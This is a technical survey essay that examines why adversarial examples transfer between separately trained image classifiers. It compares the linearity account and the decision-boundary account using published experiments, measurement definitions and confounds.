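# Transfer of adversarial examples between models as a test of rival explanations

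## What transfer is and how it is measured

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would still give it the original label. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the best-known case, in which the image classifier GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph as a panda but labels it a gibbon, with high confidence, after very faint noise is added.

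An attacker normally needs a model's weights to compute such noise, because the weights determine which pixels matter. But the resulting example often also fools a second model with different weights, and sometimes a different design and different training data. This is called transfer. The attacker builds the example against a surrogate model, then tries it on a separately trained target model (many papers say "source" and "victim" instead). Transfer worries security engineers because it allows an attack on a model whose weights the attacker has never seen. It is also evidence about why adversarial examples exist, and proponents of several rival explanations cite it as support.

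### Gradients, boundaries and budgets

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one class from a fixed list. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $x$ is a list of 150,528 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. The loss $J(x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on $x$ when the correct label is $y$. It is near zero when the classifier gives $y$ almost all the probability, and large when it gives almost all the probability to another class.

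Whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. The attack uses the input gradient, $\nabla_x J(x, y)$, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the input and gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Moving the input far enough in that direction usually changes the predicted class. The decision boundary is the surface in input space where the predicted class changes.

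The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change an attack may make to an input, and its meaning depends on how the change is measured. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, so a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value of every pixel move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) explains that the L2 norm stays small under many tiny changes and grows when one or a few pixels change a lot. A budget in one norm does not convert neatly into a budget in the other. The benchmark in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) sets budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 5 for L2, but an attack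 that changes all 150,528 numbers by the full 8/255 covers an L2 distance of about 12.

### One step or many

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x^{*} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

A small perturbation $r$ of $x$ changes the loss by roughly the dot product of $r$ with the input gradient. If each entry of $r$ can be anything between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$, this dot product is largest when every entry has size $\epsilon$ and the sign of the matching entry of the gradient. Under an L2 budget of $\epsilon$, it is largest when $r$ is a step of length $\epsilon$ along the gradient, which gives $x^{*} = x + \epsilon \, \nabla_x J / \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_2$.

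This is exact only where the loss really is a flat slope. Real losses bend, so a stronger attack takes small steps and computes the gradient afresh after each one. This is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool for testing robustness:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

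Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves an image that has left the budget back to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each number to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The method is called descent because it lowers the negative of the loss, which raises the loss itself. The search can start at $x$ or at a random point within the budget. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which benchmarks more than a hundred attacks, uses a budget of 16/255 with ten steps of 1.6/255 for ordinary attacks.

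Both formulas as written produce untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong class that the attacker has chosen. The attacker replaces $y$ with that class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that class. Transfer is likewise untargeted if the second model gives any wrong answer and targeted if it gives the chosen class. Targeted transfer is much harder to achieve. One targeted attack that Wang and colleagues ran produced the chosen class every time on its surrogate, a ResNet-50 network, but only 6.2% of the time on a VGG-16 network.

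### How transfer came to light

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and also reported that these examples transfer between models. They had expected, or at least thought it natural to expect, that the exact form of a minimal perturbation would be a random artifact of one training run. A network starts from random weights, sees its training data in some order, and ends with one of a vast number of possible settings, so a fault peculiar to one setting should not recur in another.

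They tested this on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They split the 60,000 training images into two halves, trained two networks of different shapes on one half, and trained a third network, with the same shape as the first, on the other half. Then they built adversarial examples from test images, searching for the smallest perturbation that would fool the first network. By construction, these fooled it every time. The second network, which had a different shape but the same training data, misclassified 26.2% of them, and the third misclassified 5.9%.

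The third network's 5.9% error was more than twice the 2.4% it made on images with random noise of about the same size. The 2.4% is close to its error on clean images. When the experimenters enlarged the perturbations from an average size of about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing their directions, the third network's error rose to 43%, while noise of size 0.1 still produced under 3%. So the directions carried over between networks that had no training images in common.

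### The transfer rate

Those percentages are plain error rates: the share of all perturbed images that a network gets wrong. That is easy to measure and mixes several things together. A cleaner quantity is the transfer rate: among inputs that both models classified correctly and whose perturbed version fools the surrogate, the share that also fools the target model. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, writes it as a conditional probability. With $f$ for the surrogate, $g$ for the target model and $x^{*}$ for the perturbed input, the untargeted version is

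$$\Pr\big[\, g(x^{*}) \neq y \;\big|\; f(x) = g(x) = y \ \text{ and } \ f(x^{*}) \neq y \,\big]$$

For the targeted version, both models must give the chosen class.

A hypothetical example illustrates the effect of the conditions. The surrogate classifies all 1,000 images in a set correctly, while the target model classifies 900 correctly and 100 incorrectly. All 1,000 images are then perturbed.

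- Of the 900 that both models had right, 600 fool the surrogate, and 240 of those 600 also fool the target model.
- The other 300 fail against the surrogate, but the target model happens to get 30 of them wrong.
- Of the 100 that the target model already had wrong, 80 fool the surrogate. The target model stays wrong on all 100.

| What goes into the count | Fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate as defined | 240 / 600 | 40% |
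| Inputs the target model already had wrong left in | 320 / 680 | 47% |
| Examples that never fooled the surrogate left in | 270 / 900 | 30% |
| Everything left in (plain error rate) | 370 / 1,000 | 37% |

The last row is close to the first only because its two distortions happen to have opposite effects. If a stronger attack fooled the surrogate on all 900 of the shared images and 40% of those (360) still transferred, the transfer rate would stay the same, but the plain error rate would rise from 37% to 46%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny makes the same criticism of earlier work that used a joint probability (here, 240 out of 1,000), which depends on both models' accuracy and the attack's success against the surrogate as well as on transfer.

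Papers measure transfer in different ways. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, counted transfer only over examples where the source model classified the clean original correctly and the adversarial version incorrectly. Wang and colleagues, like many papers that propose new attacks, count the target model's errors over all examples. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* instead reports the target models' accuracy, on the grounds that a reasonable success rate would have to be calculated on clean images that every target model classifies correctly, and that set changes whenever someone adds a model.

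### Why two published rates seldom compare

Even with one definition, transfer rates vary for reasons that have little to do with how similar the two models are. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) gives a range of "a few percent to almost 100%", depending on the models, the dataset and other factors.

Transfer success can depend heavily on the perturbation budget. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which targets commercial models that take both images and text, average success rose from 4.0% to 28.3%, 60.0% and 80.0% as the budget doubled from 4/255 up to 32/255. This effect is hard to correct for because it varies between settings. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), which tests medical-imaging models, transfer success among the convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as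 the budget increased sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. Perhaps the smallest budget was already enough for nearly every image that would transfer at all.

Transfer also depends on how far past the surrogate's boundary the example lies. An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation stops just past that boundary, and a target model whose boundary lies a little further out will still classify the example correctly. An attack that uses its whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confidently wrong as possible goes well past it. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) distinguishes the two kinds of attack and uses only the high-confidence kind because its examples transfer better. The jump from 5.9% to 43% on MNIST came only from lengthening the perturbations.

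A stronger attack does not always transfer better. Against its own ResNet-50 surrogate, the one-step method in Wang and colleagues' benchmark succeeded on 49.2% of images and the plain iterative method on 99.6%. On VGG-16 the order reversed, with 54.6% for the one-step method and 36.5% for the iterative one. They attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the iterative attack exploits details of the surrogate's loss that the target model lacks. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same reversal ten years before. Attacks designed for transfer undo it, and the best in the benchmark reached 98.8% on VGG-16 from the same surrogate at the same budget. The one-step figures also show that an unfiltered count can overstate transfer. VGG-16 made more errors than the surrogate did, so at least 5% of the images fooled VGG-16 without fooling the surrogate, and the stricter definition does not count those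 as transfer. Running time also affects the comparison. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on models with hidden weights, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) found that some attacks do noticeably better when the comparison fixes computing time instead of the number of steps.

The target model's own fragility is the confound most likely to be mistaken for a result about transfer. One of the models in the 2013 experiments was a linear classifier so heavily regularised that it misclassified 21.2% of its training images without any attack. Its error was 21.1% on adversarial examples built against a small neural network. The perturbations had no measurable effect, though the 21.1% could be misread as a transfer rate. In the other direction, examples built against the linear model gave the small network an error of 48.1%, but their perturbations were also more than twice as large, at 0.14 against 0.058,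 because the linear model took more distortion to fool. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that one attack can look more transferable than another only because it changes the image more. Wang and colleagues also point out that a widely used software library has replaced its ResNet weights with more robust ones, so "ResNet-50" in two papers may mean two targets that differ quite a lot in robustness.

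Smaller choices can also change the measured transfer rate. Whether an example transfers depends heavily on the image it started from, according to *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), so a different sample of test images can give a different rate. Saving an image in an ordinary file format rounds its pixel values, which can undo a minimal perturbation, and some target models resize and crop their inputs.

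### What the bare fact can decide

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* was early to use transfer as evidence about the cause of adversarial examples. The first explanations had blamed overfitting and the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, and Szegedy and colleagues had speculated that adversarial inputs were spread through the input space as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues asked why several highly non-linear models with excess capacity would then mislabel the same unusual points, often with the same wrong class. This is a fair argument, because transfer should be rare if the errors are accidents of one training run, and it is not rare.

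The explanations that survived all predict transfer. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) mentions shared adversarial subspaces, non-robust features and linearity as proposed explanations. Others appeal to decision boundaries that lie close together, input gradients that point in similar directions, or features that share dimensions inside the network. If two of these explanations each give transfer a 90% chance of appearing, observing it doesn't change the odds between them, no matter how many pairs of models one tests.

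Only a measurement for which the accounts imply different results can change those odds. The predictions might differ on which pairs of models transfer best, which wrong class the target model gives, how many independent directions fool both models, or when an example should fail to transfer. The earlier confounds matter more here because these predictions are nearly always comparisons. Suppose an account implies that examples from one kind of surrogate transfer better than those from another. If the better surrogate in the experiment also produced larger perturbations or pushed its examples further past the boundary, that alone could explain the difference in transfer rates.

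## The linearity account: models resemble the same linear classifier

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because models are too linear, rather than too non-linear. They first made the argument for a linear classifier, then extended it to deep networks, which they said behave enough like linear classifiers for the same attack to work.

### Small changes that add up

A two-class linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks a class according to whether the total (the score) is above or below zero. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ to the input changes the score by $w^\top \eta$. The gradient of the score is just $w$, so the sign step that raises it most is $\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$, which gives

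$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The sum of the weights' absolute values is their L1 norm. With $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$, this norm is $mn$, and the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If the signs of the perturbation match those of the weights, each input adds 0.001 to the score, which moves by 1 in total. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by $0.001 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03.

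Suppose a second model has weights of the same sizes, but their signs match the first model's on only 600 of the 1,000 inputs. The perturbation built for the first model pushes the second model's score by 0.001 in the intended direction 600 times and in the opposite direction 400 times, so the score moves by 0.2. That is a fifth of the effect on the first model, but about six times the effect of random signs. It will fool the second model on any example whose score is less than 0.2 from the boundary. The advantage over random signs increases with the number of inputs $n$, because the coordinated movement grows with $n$ and the random movement only with $\sqrt{n}$. For an image of 150,528 numbers, the same 60% agreement moves the score about 78 times as far as random signs do.

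### From one linear model to many deep ones

Designers have kept deep networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train. A ReLU, the most common unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an attack designed for a linear model should therefore damage these networks too. On MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.25, their attack, the fast gradient sign method, produced an error rate of 99.9% on softmax regression (a linear classifier with one score per class) and 89.4% on a maxout network. The method takes a single step that is exact only for a linear function, so its success on the maxout network is decent evidence that the network is nearly linear.

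They gave two reasons for transfer. First, adversarial examples fill broad regions. A perturbation only needs a positive dot product with the loss gradient and enough length, so many directions work, and a direction that works for one model has a good chance of working for another. When they moved one image further along the attack direction, the model misclassified it across a wide range of $\epsilon$.

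To explain why different models often give the same wrong answer to an adversarial example, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposed that networks trained with current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training data. That classifier ends up with about the same weights whichever part of the data it is trained on, because otherwise it would not generalise. If deep networks approximately share those weights, they should also share the same weaknesses.

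"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the linearity account with adversarial examples built against a deep maxout network on MNIST. It gave these examples to softmax regression and to a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near particular points in input space and so is much less linear. Among the examples that fooled the maxout network, softmax regression gave the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that gap arose because the two models had different error rates. Among the examples that both the maxout network and the model being compared got wrong, softmax regression matched the maxout network's class 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

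Together, the two pairs of figures imply that about 65% of the examples fooled softmax regression and about 29% fooled the RBF network. So the more linear target was both easier to fool and more likely to make the same mistake, as the account predicts. The RBF network's 54.3% is harder to interpret. It also matched softmax regression's class 53.6% of the time, which Goodfellow and colleagues took to mean that the RBF network has a strong linear component. But some digits look alike, and a damaged 4 is likely to come out as a 9 on almost any classifier. Softmax regression's extra 30 points are therefore better evidence than the 54% agreement that both models reach. Even so, Goodfellow and colleagues admitted that some of the maxout network's errors, including some that other models repeat, fall outside what linearity can explain.

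Later work on training gives some support to the idea of a linear reference classifier. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's success at predicting labels a linear classifier could account for. On a two-class version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of that success at the end of the first phase of training, compared with 31% for a random classifier of equal accuracy. The network retained this linear part as it learned more complicated patterns.

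That result does not establish the 2014 hypothesis, for two reasons. First, several different linear classifiers do equally well on this task, and Nakkiran and colleagues note that the random starting weights could affect which one a network learns. Two networks could then each resemble a linear classifier without resembling the same one. Second, they measured agreement on ordinary images, not adversarial examples, and they warn that the network's decision boundary may still be very complex.

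### Shifting digits without consulting a model

If models share a linear weakness that comes from the data, an attack should be possible to find from the data alone. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tested this without using a surrogate model, on the task of telling 3s from 7s in MNIST. They computed the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, then shifted every test image along it towards the other class by an L2 distance of 4. The correct labels were still obvious to a person, though some images showed a faint trace of the other digit.

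| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The fully connected network did almost as badly as the linear model, even though the attack uses nothing about the network. The convolutional network kept most of its accuracy. The pattern was similar when Tramèr and colleagues used all ten digits and an L-infinity budget of 0.3, with accuracy ranging from 2% for the linear model to 66% for the convolutional network. The attack also worked on a malware dataset, where changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features per program cut a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%. People usually use convolutional networks for images, so the relative resistance of these networks limits how much transfer the class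 means can explain.

The same paper proves a theorem about when such a shift must fool a model. It covers any classifier of the form $f(x) = w^\top \phi(x) + b$, where $\phi$ converts the input into features. In a neural network, $\phi$ is everything before the last layer, which is linear. Let $\delta_\phi$ be half the difference between the two class means in feature space. If a classifier is accurate and its weights point along $\delta_\phi$, shifting an average input by $\delta_\phi$ towards the other class moves it halfway to that class's mean, which is roughly at the boundary.

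The attack moves pixels, however, and the features may bend that movement. If $r$ is the shift in pixels, the resulting change in features splits into a useful part and a sideways part:

$$\phi(x+r) - \phi(x) = \alpha\, \delta_\phi + \beta\, \delta_\phi^{\perp}$$

Here $\delta_\phi^{\perp}$ is perpendicular to $\delta_\phi$ and has the same length. Write $y$ for the label, either 1 or −1, and $\Delta$ for the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\delta_\phi$. The theorem requires $\Delta$ to be well above the classifier's error rate, and the useful movement to be large enough to reach the boundary and also cancel any harm from the sideways movement:

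$$\mathbb{E}[-y\alpha] \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[|\beta|\big]$$

Tramèr and colleagues call features pseudo-linear if they preserve the direction of the shift. When a model's features meet this condition, the shift has a nonzero probability of fooling the classifier, which is a weak guarantee. They report that the linear, quadratic and fully connected models met this condition and the convolutional network did not.

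The fraction in this condition looks too small. If a weight vector of length 1 has a component $\Delta$ along $\delta_\phi$, its component along a perpendicular direction can be as large as $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$, not $1-\Delta$. For the fully connected network, where $\Delta$ is 0.68, correcting this raises the fraction from 0.47 to 1.08. The linear model is unaffected because its features are the pixels and $\beta$ is zero, but the guarantees for the quadratic and fully connected models are less secure. The correction doesn't affect the accuracies in the table, which were measured.

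A more recent theorem includes the training process. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, studied two-layer ReLU networks trained on data that forms well-separated clusters. They proved that the trained networks classify new data well but can be fooled by a perturbation much smaller than the distance between clusters. Because this perturbation depends only on the data distribution, it transfers across inputs and trained networks. A robust ReLU network exists for the same data, but training doesn't find it. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, showed that replacing the ReLU with a polynomial version of it makes the trained network robust on data of this kind. That fits Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 suggestion that less linear units would resist attack, at least in this simple setting. When they tried quadratic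 units, however, every model that was non-linear enough to resist attack fitted its training data badly.

### What can be proved about shared directions

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that some attack directions must be shared. Their result for linear classifiers needs only a few lines. Take a training set that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, and let $w^*$ be the weights of the separator that leaves the widest gap between the classes. A standard result gives $w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, where no $\alpha_i$ is negative and $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. For any other linear classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$ that also separates the data,

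$$w^\top w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, w^\top x_i = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \,(w^\top x_i + b) > 0$$

We can add the constant $b$ because the $\alpha_i y_i$ sum to zero. Every $y_i(w^\top x_i + b)$ is positive because the classifier gets every training example right. So moving an input against its label along $w^*$ steadily lowers the correct class's score on every such classifier and eventually changes the prediction. Charles and colleagues extend this to two linear classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source. With high probability, a single direction is adversarial for both classifiers on most of both training sets, provided each classifier is confidently right about most of its own data.

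The result for neural networks is more limited. It covers two-layer ReLU networks whose output weights are all non-negative, which forces the inputs given one of the two labels to form a convex region (one with no dents or holes). If one training example lies inside that region and another lies outside, some flat face of the region separates them, and moving in the direction from the first to the second crosses that face from any starting point inside. This direction therefore changes the label under every network of this type that fits the data, but only for inputs that start with that one label.

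These theorems put no limit on how far the input has to move. In the ReLU case the direction is the difference between two examples of opposite classes, and a 3 moved far enough towards a 7 will look like a 7 to a person too. So the theorems show that models share directions in which their answers change, but not that a small perturbation transfers.

Transfer from linear to ReLU models can also fail completely. Charles and colleagues use a dataset with two points at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) in one class and a third at (0, −1) in the other. The linear classifier with the widest margin separates the classes by height, so the attack moves the third point straight up. But a ReLU network can fit the same data by giving the third point's label to everything in a vertical strip around x = 0, in which case moving that point up never changes its predicted label.

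Their MNIST experiments gave a similar result. They trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines, each on 10,000 random images. Examples built against the networks fooled the linear models much more often than random noise did, but examples built against the linear models fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise. This fits poorly with the linearity account, because a network that closely resembled the linear classifier should be vulnerable to attacks on it. The class means did much better against the fully connected network in the 3-versus-7 task, so perhaps a support vector machine's weights poorly represent whatever linear function networks share.

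### The linear-region objection

A ReLU network divides the input space into many regions, and inside each region its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a method for finding every region that a straight line passes through. They took the linearity account to assume that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region, and found this false. On a normally trained MNIST network, the line from an image to its adversarial version crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as a line of equal length in a random direction.

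Tramèr and colleagues found even stronger evidence against this strict form of the account. They searched for adversarial examples only inside the region that contained the original image. On one fully connected network, with an L2 budget of 5, the search failed for every image they tried, though the ordinary one-step attack always succeeded. On a smaller network the search succeeded for 93% of images, but only 17% of these examples transferred, compared with 95% of those from the one-step attack. Part of that difference may be due to how far each kind of example lay past the surrogate's boundary.

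But the 2014 argument requires only that the slope stay roughly the same along the path, which can cross many linear regions. Goodfellow and colleagues described the class scores in their plot as piecewise linear. A line made of 100 short pieces with slopes alternating between 0.95 and 1.05 rises almost exactly as a straight line would, while a line made of two equally long pieces with slopes 1 and −1 ends at the height where it started. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) found that the number of regions can also be misleading in real networks. As a ResNet grew, its number of regions kept rising, but beyond a certain size its departure from a straight line fell.

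Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, give a precise version of the weaker condition. If a score $f$ were exactly linear, the boundary would be at a distance of $|f(x)| / \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert$ from $x$. It is enough that the gradient changes by much less than its own length within about that distance:

$$\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x+v) \rVert \ll \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert \quad \text{whenever} \quad \lVert v \rVert \lesssim \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert}$$

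Bartlett and colleagues proved that ReLU networks of fixed depth with random weights, despite their many linear regions, are very probably close enough to linear that a small step along the gradient flips the answer. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that broader geometric arguments can explain why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why a simple gradient step finds them. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay this close to linear.

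The evidence on trained networks is mixed. Tramèr and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss on a small MNIST network with smooth units, and found so little that the best perturbation under a curved approximation almost coincided with the gradient. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the single-region assumption was stronger than necessary, so they tested a weaker form by comparing the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path to the adversarial one. They found an average difference of over 250% and concluded that the weaker form fails too.

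How much this weakens the account depends on which gradient they compared. The attack follows the gradient of the loss, which changes length even for a linear classifier. In the two-class case, its length is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives the correct class. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.1 along the path, the gradient becomes 90 times longer without changing direction, and the attack works as the account describes. If the 250% refers to the gradients of the class scores, it is a serious problem for the account, because a linear score has the same gradient everywhere. So the objection defeats the strict form of the account and leaves it unclear whether the weaker form holds for trained networks.

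Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear regions along a line than ordinary ones. This is compatible with the claim that vulnerable models are too linear, because the harm comes from steep slopes that continue over a distance. A function that is constant around each training image is also linear there, but its slope is zero.

### Making the surrogate more linear

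Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested the account on larger networks by changing how linear the surrogate is. They removed the ReLUs from the last two blocks of layers in a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10. With an iterative attack and an L-infinity budget of 0.03, the success rate against a separately trained wide ResNet rose from 64.3% to 76.7%. Retraining the altered surrogate to recover its lost accuracy raised this to 91.4%. Results on two other targets were similar.

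Removing more ReLUs didn't always help, and with a one-step attack, removing them without retraining lowered success from 39.5% to 28.7%. Guo and colleagues explain that a linear surrogate that classifies badly has input gradients unlike those of its targets. They consider the 2014 hypothesis only partly verified, which seems right. The experiment shows that a more linear surrogate gives better attack directions, but it doesn't show that the targets are close to linear, since they kept all their ReLUs. If similar gradients explain transfer, we would expect the same improvement, provided that removing ReLUs makes the surrogate's gradients less specific to that network.

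## The boundary account: separately trained models draw nearly the same boundaries

A perturbation that fools two models has to move the input across a decision boundary of each. The boundary account attributes transfer to how close together these boundaries lie. If they are much closer to each other than to the input, a perturbation that crosses one only has to be slightly longer to cross the other. The boundaries can have any shape, so the account does not require either model to be close to linear.

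### Measuring the gap between two boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues turned this idea into two distances. Take a direction $d$, a vector of length 1, and move an image $x$ along it until the model $f$ changes its answer. The distance travelled is the minimum distance:

$$\mathrm{MinDist}_d(f, x) = \min\{\epsilon > 0 : f(x + \epsilon d) \neq f(x)\}$$

The inter-boundary distance is the gap between the points where two models change their answers along the same line:

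$$\mathrm{InterDist}_d(f_1, f_2, x) = \big|\,\mathrm{MinDist}_d(f_1, x) - \mathrm{MinDist}_d(f_2, x)\,\big|$$

They measured these distances in three directions. The legitimate direction leads from $x$ to the nearest test image of another class. The adversarial direction leads to an adversarial example built against the first model. The random direction leads to a random point in the input space that the first model puts in a different class from $x$.

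Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and a fully connected neural network on MNIST, and averaged the L2 distances over the test set for every pair of models. The boundary was nearest in the adversarial direction and farthest in the random one. For most pairs and directions, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the surrogate's boundary. In the legitimate direction, for example, logistic regression's boundary was about 4 from the image, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of that boundary. The pattern was the same on DREBIN, the malware dataset from the class-mean experiment. They let DREBIN's yes-or-no features take fractional values so that they could search in small steps.

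The results for the legitimate and random directions are more informative. Measuring the gap in the adversarial direction nearly repeats the transfer experiment, because the distance to the target model's boundary along that direction roughly determines which perturbations will transfer. The other two directions are not chosen to fool a model, so small gaps there are separate evidence that the models draw similar boundaries.

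When the support vector machine was the surrogate, however, the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger. Tramèr and colleagues think this is because their implementation trains a separate classifier for each digit against all the others, which changes the problem the attack has to solve. The support vector machine has the same boundary whether it is the surrogate or the target, and only the direction of measurement changes. Its boundary must therefore be close to the other models' boundaries along the directions that attacks on those models follow, but far from them along the directions that attacks on the support vector machine follow. This matches the imbalance that Charles and colleagues found between support vector machines and neural networks.

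Tramèr and colleagues also tested a target model that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The surrogate was an ordinary network whose boundary was 1.64 away on average in the adversarial direction. The gap to a second ordinary network averaged 0.32, and the gap to the adversarially trained one averaged 0.63. Even if the trained network's boundary is always the farther of the two, a perturbation needs an average length of only

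$$1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27$$

to cross both. That is less than half of the budget of 5, so the typical example transfers. They concluded that adversarial training had hardly moved the boundary, and that such defences stop direct attacks mainly by spoiling the gradient that the attacker follows.

The conclusion depends on the budget, and 5 is large. When a digit is moved toward a real digit of another class, logistic regression's prediction changes at a distance of about 4. With a budget of 2, the same averages would imply transfer to the ordinary network, for which a perturbation of 1.96 is enough, but not to the adversarially trained one.

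### Maps of decision regions

Averages along single lines reveal little about the shape of a boundary. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) changed a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions at once, along the input gradient of VGG-16 and along a random direction perpendicular to it. They then mapped the label that each of five networks gave at each point of the resulting plane. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

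The regions in which the five networks still classified the image as "anemone fish" had nearly the same outline, even though the networks' input gradients were almost perpendicular to one another. All five regions were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction.

Outside the shared outline, the networks agreed much less. Along the gradient, the first wrong label from all three ResNets was "orange", but farther out the labels differed even among the ResNets. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere on the map. This helps explain why targeted transfer is so much rarer than untargeted transfer. An untargeted attack only has to leave a region that the models share, while a targeted attack has to enter a region that may lie somewhere else in each model or be missing from the plane.

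Liu and colleagues drew a second map along the direction of a targeted perturbation they had built against four of the networks together. The four networks' regions for the target class lined up well. The fifth network, which they had not used to build the perturbation, also had a region for that class, but it was much smaller.

Only VGG-16's map had a small hole of wrong answers inside the correct region. An adversarial example in that hole fools VGG-16 and no other network. Liu and colleagues suggest that such holes may partly explain why very small perturbations transfer badly. However, the maps are all based on a single photograph, so they illustrate the boundary account more than they test it.

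### How far boundaries recur between training runs

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), made the comparison on a larger scale. They picked three CIFAR-10 training images at random, took the plane through all three, and recorded the class each network gave at each of 2,500 points in it. Their reproducibility score is the share of points at which two networks give the same class, averaged over 500 such planes.

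The table compares networks that differ only in their random seeds. The vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer both cut an image into patches and are not convolutional networks. The figures for test images come from the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*

| Architecture | Agreement on test images | Agreement across the planes |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 96.2% | 86.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 83.7% |
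| Vision transformer | 86.9% | 75.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.6% | 66.5% |

Two ResNet-18s disagree on about 4% of test images but on about 16% of the points in these planes, so their boundaries differ by more than their predictions on real images suggest. Agreement across the planes also depends on the training method. It was 79.8% for ResNet-18s trained with the Adam optimiser and 87.2% for those trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which is designed to find weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift a little.

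The convolutional networks all drew similar regions despite their different architectures. The vision transformer, the MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network differed substantially from the convolutional networks and from one another. Distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher network's outputs, brought the student's regions closer to the teacher's in almost every pairing.

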